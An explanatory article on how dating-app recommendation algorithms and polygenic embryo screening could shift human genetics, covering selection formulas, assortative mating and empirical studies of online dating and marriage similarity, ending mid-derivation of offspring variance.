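# Dating algorithms, embryo screening and human evolution

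## How a population's genes change from one generation to the next

Population geneticists use the word evolution for any change in a population's genetic make-up from one generation to the next, even if it is quick and produces no new species. If a country's children carry some versions of genes slightly more often than their parents' generation did, its population has evolved a little. For most of human history, disease, famine, custom and personal taste determined which people passed on their genes. Software now has some influence too. Dating platforms influence who meets whom by ranking profiles. Clinics that offer in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which embryologists fertilise eggs outside the body, can use software to rank the resulting embryos from pictures or DNA. Whether any of this could change the genes of whole populations, by how much and how fast, is a question for quantitative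 genetics, which studies traits that vary by degree, such as height. In Daily Maverick (2025), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks raised the wider question of how a world full of different AI systems might alter natural selection.

Software can affect who pairs with whom, who has children and how many, and which embryo a clinic transfers to the womb. When people pair with partners like themselves, the main result is that genetic values vary more among the children, while the average stays the same. Differences in family size and choosing among embryos can both change the average. A dating app may well affect both pairing, by making couples more alike, and family size, by finding partners for people who would otherwise have stayed single and childless. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, but people often confuse the two when they talk casually about apps and evolution.

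### Variants, scores and heritability

According to *Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, one copy of the human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters on 23 chromosomes. Most cells hold two copies, one from each parent. A gene variant is a version of a stretch of DNA that only some people carry. The most common kind is a difference in a single letter, and a typical person has about 5 million of these relative to a standard reference sequence. Together with longer insertions, deletions and rearrangements, these differences cover about 0.4% of the genome. Most do not affect how the genome works.

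Traits such as height depend on very many variants, each with a tiny effect. *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics*, a review of how genes affect responses to drugs, cites a study of 5.4 million people that linked 12,111 separate variants to height. In this type of study, called a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers measure millions of variants in each participant and then, for one variant at a time, estimate how the trait differs between people with no copies, one copy or two. Because the effects are so small, the number of variants a study finds depends heavily on its sample size. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* that the first large GWAS of education, in 2013, had about 125,000 participants and found three variants that together explained about 0.02% of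 the differences between people. Later studies reached 3 million participants and found thousands of variants.

A polygenic score adds these small effects up for one person:

score = (effect of variant 1 × copies carried) + (effect of variant 2 × copies carried) + …

Someone with two copies of a variant whose estimated effect is 0.02, one copy of a variant with effect −0.01, and no copies of a third would have a score of 0.03. Real scores add up the effects of thousands or millions of variants. Researchers usually rescale scores so that the average in their sample is 0 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 1. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

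A score estimates, often poorly, a person's genetic value for a trait, which is the true total of the effects of all their variants. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the best education score explains 12–16% of the differences in education among Europeans. They also note that the underlying data come overwhelmingly from people of European ancestry and disproportionately from the better-off.

Genetic variance measures how widely genetic values are spread in a population. Heritability is that variance divided by the total variance of the trait, so it runs from 0 to 1. According to MedlinePlus, the health information site of the US National Library of Medicine, a heritability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variability in a given population is associated with genetic differences, not that the trait is 70% genetic in any one person. A change in environment can therefore change heritability even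 if the population's genes stay the same. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the heritability of educational attainment among women in Europe rose from 5% for those born in 1900–1909 to 58% for those born in the 1980s, possibly because schooling improved and barriers fell.

Heritability estimates also depend on the method used. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares two kinds of estimate, one from comparing identical with fraternal twins and the other from whole-genome sequences. For height they nearly agree, at about 0.8 and 0.7. For body mass index they are about 0.7 and 0.3, so a genetic response predicted from the twin estimate will be more than twice as large.

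### What else gets into a score

A GWAS finds variants that correlate with a trait. Some affect the trait in the person who carries them, which geneticists call a direct genetic effect. Others correlate with it for reasons unrelated to the carrier's biology. Morris, Davies and colleagues (2020) illustrate the main reasons with two examples in *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*. In a mixed sample, variants that are more common in East Asia than in Europe will correlate with chopstick use, though the reason people use chopsticks is cultural. This is population stratification, in which ancestry and environment vary together. In the second example, parents with variants that favour education may fill the house with books, so their children inherit the variants and also grow up with the books.

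Assortative mating, in which partners resemble each other more than they would by chance, also distorts GWAS estimates. When educated people marry each other, their children tend to inherit many education-linked variants together. The estimated effect of each variant then includes part of the effects of the others, so it is too large.

Researchers try to remove ancestry differences with statistical corrections, but Morris and colleagues cite a study in which geographical structure was still visible after correction for 100 dimensions of ancestry. Family data handle this problem better because a parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one at random, so which copy a child receives does not depend on the family's neighbourhood, books or origins. The copy the parent did not pass on serves as a control. If it also predicts how the child turns out, something other than the child's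 own DNA must explain that link. *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes* describes an Icelandic study by Kong and colleagues (2018) in which education scores built from the parents' untransmitted variants were 30% as strongly associated with children's education as the children's own scores.

Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, applied this logic to 34 traits. For each variant they split the ordinary GWAS effect into two parts:

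GWAS effect ≈ direct effect + effect of the untransmitted copies

In the samples of European ancestry, factors unrelated to direct effects made up 10.7% of the variation in GWAS effects for height and 48.3% for education. The measured variants could account for around 14% of educational differences by the ordinary method and around 7% through direct effects alone.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. If people with high education scores have fewer children, the variants in that score become rarer, whatever the reason they are in it, but it is unclear how much schooling would decline as a result. The average scores of two populations cannot be compared, because the difference may come from variants that track cultural differences without affecting schooling. Embryos from one couple share their ancestry and would grow up in the same home, so only the variants' direct effects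 can help predict differences between them. This is one reason scores are less accurate among siblings. *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* (Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert, 2026) examines this loss of accuracy.

### Chance and selection

Leaving aside migration and new mutations, variants become more common or rarer in two ways. One is random drift. Some people have more children than others by chance, and each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so the frequencies of variants fluctuate. NHGRI's glossary entry *Genetic Drift* notes that this mainly affects small, isolated populations. In an idealised population of 50 people, a variant with a frequency of 50% will typically move by about 5 percentage points in a generation through chance alone. In a population of 5 million, the typical move is under 0.02 of a percentage point. Even after a run of chance rises,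 drift is as likely to make a variant rarer as more common.

Selection is the systematic part: some genotypes leave more offspring, or clinics choose them more often as embryos, and the make-up of the next generation shifts accordingly. Geneticists have two standard formulas for the selection response, the resulting change in the population average. Animal and plant breeders use the breeder's equation:

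response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average value of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average for their whole generation. If the selection differential for height is 1 cm and the heritability is 0.7, the children should be 0.7 cm taller on average than their parents' generation. The other 0.3 cm of the parents' extra height came from good food, chance and other influences that don't change DNA.

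The formula assumes that the trait itself causes the differences in reproduction, or that the calculation includes every genetically related trait that does, as Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*. This may be nearly true on a farm, where the breeder picks animals for the trait, but the equation performs badly in natural populations.

The Robertson–Price identity assumes less. It works directly on genetic values:

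change in the mean genetic value = covariance of genetic value with relative number of offspring

A person's relative number of offspring is their number of children divided by the average. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Each person's difference from the average on one quantity is multiplied by their difference from the average on the other, and the covariance is the average of these products over everyone.

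For example, a population might consist of three equal-sized groups with polygenic scores of −1, 0 and +1, which average 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 children respectively. The overall average is 2.0 children, and the average score is 0.

| Score | Average number of children | Relative number | Score × (relative number − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.1 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

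The average of the last column is −0.10 ÷ 3, or about −0.033, so the next generation's mean score falls by about 0.033 points. Counting the ties between parents and children gives the same answer. With 100 people in each group, there are 210, 200 and 190 ties, 600 in all, and the average parental score over those ties is (190 − 210) ÷ 600 = −0.033. This is also the children's average, because each child's expected score is midway between its parents' scores.

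The SD of the score in this invented population is about 0.82 points, so the fall is 0.04 SD. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, suggest as a rule of thumb that a shift of 0.1 SD in one generation might count as "substantive". A fall of that size would put about 54% of the new generation below the average of their parents' generation. The fall here, caused by a family-size gap of a fifth of a child between the top and bottom thirds, is less than half as large.

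Studies of real populations use the same method. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied 409,629 British people of European ancestry. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year, then measured how the result varied with each of 33 polygenic scores. Hugh-Jones and Edwards argue that counting births is a fair measure of reproductive success in rich countries today because so few infants die.

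### The same sums for pairing and for embryos

Changing who has children with whom does not change the average, as long as each person's number of children stays the same, but it can change how widely the children are spread around that average. Suppose everyone in the worked example has two children. If people pair at random, both partners come from the same outer group (both −1 or both +1) in two couples out of nine. If everyone pairs within their own group, this happens in two couples out of three. The mean over all couples is 0 either way. But children scatter around the midpoint of their parents, so pairing within groups produces many more children far from the average, in both directions.

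Geneticists describe these cases with the genetic partner correlation, which is 0 when partners' genetic values are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. The correlation in real couples is far below 1. Krätschmer and Robinson (2026), in *A quantitative genetic model for indirect genetic effects and genomic imprinting*, derived the general result that assortative mating changes how variants combine in the children and alters the genetic variance, but does not change the frequencies of the variants or the population mean. Mating patterns do change the mean when they leave some people without children, but the Robertson–Price identity already includes that effect through differences in family size.

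The identity also applies to embryo choice because, as Hajduk and colleagues stress, it holds for a single episode of selection within one generation. The embryos are the population, and the clinic's choice takes the place of reproduction. Suppose a couple has three embryos with scores of −1, 0 and +1, and the clinic transfers the one with the highest score. The relative numbers are then 0, 0 and 3, and the covariance is exactly 1 point, which is how far the child's score is above the average of the three embryos. The average rises even though the parents have the same number of children as they would have had anyway. If such a gain occurred in one birth in a hundred, the average for all births would rise by 0.01 points.

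Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos by their polygenic scores, so it selects on those scores directly. Image-based embryo grading uses software to rank embryos from pictures or video by their chance of producing a pregnancy. It can change the average of a polygenic score only if the embryos it ranks highly also tend to have higher or lower scores.

### Correlation with family size is enough

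Natural selection can make a variant more or less common even if the variant doesn't affect how many children people have. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui write that "natural selection is a matter of correlation not causation". Variants associated with longer schooling will become rarer if people who study for longer have fewer children, even if the reason is the price of housing or the hours that employers expect. A dating app could therefore, in principle, select on education-linked variants without handling any DNA, by making it easier or harder for graduates to form families. The selection would stop or reverse if the link between schooling and number of children did.

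However, reproduction has to be correlated with genetic values for the trait, not just with the trait itself. Hajduk and colleagues followed 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, over 26 breeding seasons in Canberra. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive to independence, and nestling weight was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation would predict heavier birds in the next generation. But when the researchers used the family tree to separate genetic from other influences, they found no sign that genes for higher weight were associated with survival. On a standardised scale, the association between weight itself and survival was 0.108 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.187), while the genetic association was −0.025 (−0.19 to 0.107). Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions improved both. It is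 at least as easy to make this mistake when studying people. If well-off people are both taller and more likely to marry, it does not follow that variants for height are spreading.

A real genetic shift may be invisible in the trait. Hugh-Jones and Edwards convert a change in genetic values into a change in the trait, each measured in its own SDs, by multiplying by the square root of the heritability. If height has a heritability of 0.7 and an SD of 7 cm, a shift of 0.1 SD in genetic values for height changes height by about 0.08 SD, or roughly 0.6 cm. This calculation assumes that the environment stays fixed, which it seldom does over a generation.

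In Hugh-Jones and Edwards's data on white Americans, mostly born between 1920 and 1960, the polygenic scores under the strongest selection often moved in the opposite direction from the traits themselves. Years of schooling, IQ results, age at first birth, life expectancy and the share of people who didn't smoke all rose in the later twentieth century, while the estimated genetic trends went the other way. For asthma and depressive symptoms, the trait and the genetic trend moved in the same direction. Hugh-Jones and Edwards call their corrected estimates best guesses, and the uncertainty ranges for many of them include zero. They still infer that environmental change affected these traits much more than genetic change did over the period.

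## Do dating platforms make partners more alike?

A dating platform can change how widely genetic values vary among children if it makes partners more or less alike. The effect on a whole country depends first on how many couples meet through a platform.

### How many couples meet online

Estimates of the share of Americans who met a partner through a dating platform range from about one in eight to more than half, because the surveys count different people. Pew Research Center (2020) found that in October 2019, 12% of American adults had at some time married, or been in a committed relationship with, someone they first met on a dating site or app. The other 88% include single people and couples who married long before such sites existed. The share is higher among recent couples. Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025* reports a survey by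 the wedding-planning company The Knot of nearly 17,000 American couples who had married in 2024 or were planning weddings for 2025. About 27% had met through a dating site or app.

The highest figure comes from How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a survey that researchers at Stanford and the University of New Mexico have run since 2009. Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, an article on the website of the Christian campaign group Focus on the Family, reports the survey's latest result that more than 50% of couples who met in 2021 did so online. This figure counts new couples, many of whom will never marry, and fewer people met in bars or at work that year during the pandemic.

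*Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, by Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey of people in 50 countries. Of the 6,646 who had a partner, 16% had met that partner online, which included social media. The share was 21% among those whose relationship began in 2010 or later. Everyone was recruited from a survey company's internet panels, which miss people who seldom go online, so the true shares are probably lower. The paper also cites national studies that found shares of 15.2% in Switzerland, 17.5% in Canada, and 10.9% among British couples who met between 2008 and 2012.

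The effect on the next generation's genes depends on the share of births to couples who met this way, which none of these surveys measured. The Knot's 27% is probably the closest figure for the United States, although many parents never marry.

### How a platform decides who sees whom

A platform has far more profiles than any user will look at, so it has to select which ones to show and in what order. Users control part of this selection with filters, which remove everyone outside a chosen age range, distance or other category. Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, checked eleven American platforms in 2022. Ten let users filter by race, education or both, in some cases only for a fee. Tinder, the most popular, had neither filter. In a survey by the same researchers, 59% of people who had used online dating had filtered by age, 47% by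 distance, 23% by race and 15% by education.

Software ranks the profiles that remain. The dating websites of the 2000s relied heavily on questionnaires; eHarmony's had 258 questions (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, 2026). Phone apps largely replaced questionnaires with swiping, in which a user sees one profile at a time and either likes it or passes. Each swipe gives the platform information about the user's taste.

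Collaborative filtering is a common way to learn from such data. If Anna and Beth have liked many of the same men, and Anna also liked Carl, the software will tend to show Carl to Beth. It needs no information about why either woman would like him. One version, matrix factorisation, uses past likes to estimate a short list of numbers for each user. It predicts whether one user will like another by multiplying their two lists number by number and adding up the results.

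A shop can stop there, because a book doesn't have to like its buyer. A dating app needs a reciprocal recommender, a system that suggests people to each other and succeeds only if both accept. Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki (2022), in *Matching Theory-Based Recommender Systems in Online Dating*, describe how this works on Tapple, a Japanese app with more than 7 million registered users. From past likes and replies, the system predicts how much a man would like a particular woman, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much she would like him. It combines the two predictions into one score and shows each user the highest-scoring people first. A popular way to combine them is the harmonic mean:

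reciprocal score = 2 × (his liking for her) × (her liking for him) ÷ (sum of the two)

If his predicted liking for her is 0.9 but hers for him is only 0.1, the pair's score is 0.18. If both predictions are 0.5, the score is 0.5. An ordinary average would rate the two pairs equally, even though the first pair is unlikely to get together.

Reciprocal scores don't stop attention from concentrating on a few people. Suppose all the men on an app agree about which women are attractive, and all the women agree about the men. Each man then appeals equally to every woman, so the app ranks women for him only by their popularity, and every man sees the same women at the top of his list. Tomita and colleagues report this pattern, called popularity bias, in which a few "super stars" receive a large share of all likes, more than they have time to consider. Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit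 of mates in online dating markets*, found the same concentration in messages that users of an American dating site sent in January 2014. Most people in the four cities they studied received a handful of messages at most. The most popular person, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504 that month.

Tomita and colleagues were trying to spread attention more evenly with matching theory, the branch of economics that studies how two groups pair up when everyone has preferences and limited capacity. Their system estimates the probability that a pair would match in a balanced market:

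match probability = exp(average of the two likings) × √(his chance of staying unmatched) × √(her chance of staying unmatched)

The square roots lower the score that someone in heavy demand has with everybody, because that person has a small chance of staying unmatched. If one woman has a 4% chance of staying unmatched and another has a 64% chance, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.8. If a man likes both women equally and both like him equally, his score with the second is four times as high. The system finds the chances of staying unmatched by adjusting them repeatedly until each person's probabilities, including that of staying unmatched, add up to 1.

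This also affects how alike couples would be. If everyone agrees about who is attractive, the formula becomes a term for the man multiplied by a term for the woman. Among men who match, popular men are then no more likely than others to match with a popular woman. Actual users still decide whom to like, and their choices may undo some of this.

Outsiders know much less about most other platforms. Kowal and colleagues note that the rules behind recommendations are unclear enough that users experiment with photos and swiping patterns to get better results. Hwang and colleagues could not get usage figures by state, which companies keep private, and they cite another team that tried and failed to find out at which colleges Tinder first promoted itself. One of the data sources used by Ershov and colleagues did not cover Tinder and Bumble from 2019, because apps could choose whether to let it track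 them. Researchers therefore have to infer platforms' effects from web searches, volunteers' phones and marriage statistics. The couples in their data had all formed by 2024, too early to show any effect of the AI features that platforms added in 2025 and 2026.

### Two opposite predictions

Meeting online could make partners less alike because it gives people a wider choice of partners. Ershov and colleagues point out that schools and workplaces bring together people with similar education and income, and neighbourhoods bring together people of similar race and income. Couples who meet in these places will resemble each other even if nobody prefers a similar partner. Suppose 80% of a graduate's colleagues are graduates, compared with 40% of single people in her city. If she has no preference about education, her chance of ending up with a graduate is 80% when she meets her partner at work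 and 40% when an app shows her single people from the whole city at random.

But if she prefers graduates and the app has an education filter, her chance rises to 100%. Easy searching helps people get what they want, and many want someone similar. According to Bruch and Newman's summary of earlier research on dating sites, people overwhelmingly seek partners of their own race and education level, but tend to pursue the best-looking and highest-earning people. Software that learns from likes could detect the preference for similarity and act on it without anyone setting a filter.

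Couples can also end up alike even when nobody wants a similar partner. If everyone pursues the same few people, the most desirable people pair off first, then the next most desirable, and so on. Bruch and Newman ranked users by the messages they received, giving more weight to messages from people who were themselves in demand. On average, men wrote to women 26% further up the ranking than themselves, and women wrote to men 23% further up. Replies became less common as the gap widened. This process tends to produce couples of similar rank and, because rank varied with age and education, some similarity in those as well.

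The balance between these effects could easily differ from one platform to another, and even from one user to another.

### New marriages and eleven platforms

Hwang and colleagues tested this on American marriages. Their main data come from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, and cover 766,074 heads of household who married between 2008 and 2018 at ages 20 to 50. Of these, 87.7% had a spouse of the same race, in the survey's categories, and 44.2% had a spouse with the same level of education, on a five-level scale.

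The government survey doesn't record how couples met, so the researchers estimated each platform's popularity in each state and year from the number of Google searches for its name. They then checked whether same-race or same-education marriages became rarer in a state when a platform became more popular there, after allowing for the state's own trend and for nationwide changes. They also adjusted for factors such as age, education, the proportion of single people and local racial attitudes.

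The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, when a platform's popularity rises by one standard deviation. The calculation includes all eleven platforms together. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Platform | Race filter | Education filter | Same-race marriages | Same-education marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | no | no | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| eHarmony | paid | paid | −0.4* | +0.4 |
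| Match.com | paid | paid | +0.5* | −0.2 |
| Zoosk | yes | yes | +0.5* | −0.2 |
| Plenty of Fish | yes | yes | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black People Meet | yes | yes | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Bumble | paid | paid | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| OkCupid | yes | yes | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Hinge | yes | paid | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| MeetMe | no | yes | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Coffee Meets Bagel | yes | yes | 0.0 | −0.4* |

Tinder's estimate is the largest, at 0.9 points, but its standard error is about 0.5 points, so it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. When Tinder is the only platform in the calculation, the estimate is the same size and is significant. Several other checks support it. States where Tinder became popular had not already been diverging from the rest. The estimate barely changes when the calculation uses only the years around Tinder's launch, and it is larger for people born after 1980 and for those with internet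 access at home, as expected if Tinder were the cause.

Hwang and colleagues note that 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the 3-point fall in same-race marriage over the decade in their data. This only compares the sizes of the two numbers. Tinder would account for that share of the fall if its popularity had risen by exactly one standard deviation.

The other results need more caution, because about one of the 22 estimates would pass the 5% test by luck even if no platform had any effect. The estimates also only partly match which platforms offer race filters. Match.com and Zoosk have one and are associated with more same-race marriages, while Tinder has none and is associated with fewer. But eHarmony also has a race filter and is associated with fewer. The researchers suggest that platforms attract different kinds of people, so a site whose users are open to dissimilar partners may produce mixed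 couples whatever tools it offers.

The results for education are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The standard error on Tinder's estimate is 0.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 1.6 points fewer same-education marriages to 1.2 points more. That range includes a change as large as the one for race.

Hwang and colleagues also used data on more than 3.5 million people to examine whether online dating changes how many people marry or divorce. About 4.3% had married and 2.4% had divorced in the year of the survey. Greater combined popularity of the eleven platforms made no clear difference to either figure. The largest apparent effect was a fall in divorce of less than 0.05 percentage points.

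### Who uses the race filter

Hwang and colleagues surveyed 1,986 White or Black Americans born between 1971 and 1991. The survey, conducted in early 2022, asked about each serious relationship, meaning one in which the couple had married, become engaged, lived together or made a similar commitment. For people with at least two such relationships, the researchers could compare partners the same person had met online and offline. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between people who date online and people who don't, but it left a small sample of 402 people and 976 relationships.

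In densely populated states, partners who met online were about 9 percentage points less likely to be of the same race than partners who met offline. The difference disappeared among people with a strong preference for a same-race partner. In sparsely populated states, meeting online made no clear difference overall, but it raised the chance of a same-race partner by 33 percentage points more for people who had used a race filter than for people who had not. The increase came mainly from filter users who strongly preferred their own race. People with the same preference who had not used a filter were not clearly more likely to find a same-race partner online.

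We would expect this if filters help people act on a preference that is hard to satisfy locally. But the 33-point estimate comes from 195 people, and its 95% range runs from about 4 to 62 points. The survey also didn't record whether the filter was on when someone met a particular partner.

Partners met online were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a college degree, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Using an education filter made no clear difference. Relationships that began online did not end noticeably sooner or later than the same person's other relationships.

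### County data from the desktop and mobile eras

Ershov and colleagues measured actual use of dating platforms rather than web searches, and worked with counties rather than states. For the desktop era, 2002 to 2013, they used the browsing records of tens of thousands of households a year. For the mobile era, 2017 to 2023, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, they used two panels of people who let companies track their phones. They then calculated the average number of sessions on dating platforms per household or person in each county and year.

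A county with many single people may have both heavy dating-platform use and few marriages, so simply comparing heavy-use with light-use counties would be misleading. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects a county's couples only by changing dating-platform use there. Their main instrument was platform use in counties 20 to 100 km away. An app becomes more useful when more people within reach are on it, so a surge in one county should attract users in nearby counties. The researchers took only the part of local use that nearby conditions could predict and related it to marriages, divorces and the mix of couples a year later.

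By this method, 1% more dating sessions in the desktop era led to 0.50% more divorces and no clear change in marriages. Desktop use by people under 35 went with more marriages, while the extra divorces went with use by people over 35, who were more likely to be married already. In the mobile era, 1% more sessions led to 0.40% fewer marriages and 0.33% fewer divorces. The exception was apps for LGBTQ+ users, where more use went with slightly more marriages.

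Ershov and colleagues explain the contrast with a model of search. In their account, detailed desktop profiles helped people find better matches but also gave married people a reason to look elsewhere. Swiping made it so easy to see the next profile that users kept looking instead of settling. But the model allows marriages and divorces to either rise or fall, so fitting these results isn't strong support for it.

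To measure similarity between partners, they used data on 8.1 million married people from the American Community Survey. For every 1% more desktop sessions, the share of couples with the same level of education was about 0.03 of a percentage point lower, mainly because more wives had more education than their husbands. The share of same-race couples did not change with desktop use. For every 1% more mobile app sessions, the share of same-race couples was an estimated 0.064% higher, or a little under 0.06 of a percentage point, with no clear change for education. In both eras, the share of couples in which both partners worked fell as use rose, and the share in which the wife earned more than her husband did not clearly change.

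There are good reasons to doubt these figures, especially their size. An instrument has to predict local use well, and a common rule of thumb is that its test statistic should be at least 10. The statistic is about 2 for the mobile result on race and 3 for the desktop result on education. Weak instruments can give large and erratic estimates. Ordinary regression, without the instrument, gives an effect of mobile apps on same-race couples that is about one-fortieth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ershov and colleagues argue that ordinary regression understates the effect because their measure of use is noisy, but they also warn that their instruments are weak.

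As a check, they replaced the nearby counties with randomly chosen ones, and the effects vanished. This shows that location matters, but not that dating apps are the reason, because neighbouring counties also share employers, housing markets and migration, which randomly chosen counties mostly don't. The instruments also include the nearby counties' income, population and age structure, which could well affect who marries whom locally in ways that don't involve dating apps.

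The race result also seems too large. The data cover all married couples, most of whom married years earlier. If one couple in 25 is newly married, a 1% increase in app sessions would have to raise the same-race share among newlyweds by about 1.4 points to raise the overall share by 0.06 points within a year. Divorces and people moving house could explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

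### Why the two studies disagree

One study suggests that Tinder reduces same-race marriage, while the other suggests that mobile apps increase it. The results differ partly because the studies looked at different couples. Hwang and colleagues counted only new marriages, while Ershov and colleagues counted every married couple in a county, so their figures also change when couples divorce or move. If mixed-race couples divorced or left more often in places with heavy app use, the same-race share would rise there even if apps were producing more mixed-race marriages.

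The first study's result comes mostly from Tinder's first five years, 2013 to 2018, while the second study's mobile data begin in 2017, so the periods hardly overlap. The second study also combines all apps. If Tinder makes couples more mixed and apps with race filters make them less mixed, the combined result depends on which apps people used, and that changed over the period.

The Tinder result seems the more trustworthy of the two because it concerns the marriages that an app could have influenced and its size is believable. However, it is a single result for one app, and its precision is borderline.

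The evidence on marriage and divorce is just as divided. If Ershov and colleagues are right about the mobile era, 10% more app use would mean 4% fewer marriages, a large effect. Hwang and colleagues found no such effect up to 2018. Jung and Lusher (2026), whom they cite, also measured Tinder's popularity from Google searches. That study found no effect on marriage rates but more divorce and separation. Hwang and colleagues also cite Bellou (2015), who found that the spread of broadband between 2000 and 2005 raised marriage rates among young American adults. Marriage rates affect who has children, so this uncertainty also affects any estimate of selection.

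### Couples compared by how they met

Kowal and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Switzerland and the United States in which couples who met online were less alike in education, ethnicity and religion than couples who met offline. These comparisons can't show whether meeting online caused the difference, since people who date online may already have been more open to dissimilar partners.

Evidence from South Korea is more mixed. Hwang and colleagues describe a study by Lee (2016) that used verified information to compare married couples who had met through an online dating platform with those who had met in other ways. Couples from the platform were less alike in occupation and lived further apart when they met, but they were more alike in education and some other characteristics. A larger pool and more precise searching could both contribute to this pattern. An online profile makes someone's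 education easy to see, while similarity in occupation and location may depend more on where people would otherwise have met.

Most data of this kind cover only the final couples or only the first messages. Imamura, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Assortativeness*, followed the whole process on IBJ, a Japanese marriage agency platform that checks its members' ages and incomes against official documents. Members browse profiles and send meeting requests, then go on to non-exclusive dating, exclusive dating and engagement. In 2024 they sent almost 7 million requests, and the platform recorded 7,577 engagements.

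At each stage, the researchers divided the number of pairs in the same category by the number expected from random pairing, so a ratio of 1 means no more similarity than chance. For pairs of the same age in years, the ratio was 1.69 among requests, 2.08 among couples who started dating, 2.29 among exclusive couples and 2.31 among engaged couples. Much of the similarity in age was therefore already there when members chose whom to contact, which is where profiles and search tools have their effect. Most of the rest appeared between the request and the start of dating. That step includes both the reply and the first meeting, and the figures don't separate the two.

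By contrast, there was little sorting by income on IBJ, at least among people in the same income band. The ratio stayed between 1.07 and 1.12 at every stage, barely above chance. Economists pay attention to this kind of sorting because household inequality can grow when high earners marry each other, even if individual wages stay the same. The platform's couples are older, richer and better educated than Japanese couples in general, so the IBJ result may not hold elsewhere.

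The measure is also limited because it counts exact matches, whereas the genetic effects of partner similarity depend on the correlation between partners' traits. For height, the ratio was below 1 at every stage, because men are usually taller than their partners and few couples are the same height. But partners' heights can still be closely correlated if taller women tend to pair with taller men.

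### The algorithm and the meeting place

Someone who joins a dating platform gets a larger pool of possible partners, filters and a ranking all at once. The two American studies from 2026 estimate the combined effect of all three. Neither these studies nor the Korean comparison can show how much the ranking changed outcomes compared with showing profiles in random order. The survey evidence on race filters comes closest to isolating a single tool, but people who choose to use a filter already want different things from those who don't.

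A good test would keep the pool and the filters the same, assign ranking rules at random, and follow users for long enough to see whom they marry. Tomita and colleagues point out that users affect each other, which complicates such a test. Suppose a platform gives half of its men a new ranking that steers them towards less popular women. The popular women then receive fewer likes and have more time for the other men, whose results change even though their ranking did not. Comparing the two halves would therefore mismeasure the ranking's effect. The platform could avoid most of this error by assigning the ranking to whole cities, but it would need many cities and several years.

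Companies do run experiments on real users. Tomita and colleagues cite a field experiment by Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2021), who used matching theory to make recommendations on a dating platform less unequal. Such experiments isolate the algorithm's effect, but less unequal recommendations don't show whether the couples who form are more alike. To find that out, researchers would also need to know who stayed together after leaving the platform, and most platforms stop observing couples around the time a match succeeds.

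## What similar partners do to later generations

If a dating platform made couples more alike without changing family sizes, genetic values would vary more among the children, because variants with similar effects would occur together in the same person more often.

### How variants gather in the same people

*The Effect of Assortative Mating on the Genetic Composition of a Population* (Crow and Felsenstein, 1968) illustrates this with a trait that depends on only two genes. Each gene has one version that adds 1 to the trait and another that adds nothing. Everyone carries two copies of each gene, so the trait runs from 0 to 4. If all the versions are equally common and people pair at random, the average is 2, and only one person in 16 reaches 4. If people instead pair only with partners who have the same value, the population gradually approaches a state in which half the people have 4 and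 half have 0. In that state, the average is still 2 and each version is as common as before, but the variance is four times as large.

Real couples are much less closely matched, and real traits involve thousands of variants, but the process is the same. When two tall people have a child, the child tends to receive height-raising variants from both sides. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains that when that child produces eggs or sperm, the chromosomes from its two parents exchange segments, so height-raising variants from both can end up on the same chromosome and be inherited together. These associations between variants build up until the exchange of segments breaks old ones apart as fast as new ones form.

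The association between any two variants is tiny, but these associations can add up to a substantial increase in a trait's genetic variance. In *Assortative Mating and Linkage Disequilibrium*, Hedrick (2016) modeled a two-gene trait when partners' values correlate at 0.25. The squared correlation between the genes was only 0.0059, and he concluded that the impact on genetic variance appears small. But the unsquared correlation is 0.077, which by Crow and Felsenstein's formula raises the variance in this model by 23%. With 1,000 genes, the correlation between any two gene copies falls to about 0.00017, but there are 2 million pairs of copies, and together they raise the variance by a third.

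### The result for many genes

The variance among children has two parts. The first is variation between families. A child's expected genetic value is the average of its parents' values, and averages vary more when the two parents tend to deviate in the same direction. The second is variation within families, which arises because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. When a trait depends on many genes, assortative mating hardly changes this second part. If V is the genetic variance among the parents, V0 the variance under random pairing, and m the genetic partner correlation, then:

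variance among children = V × (1 + m) ÷ 2 + V0 ÷ 2

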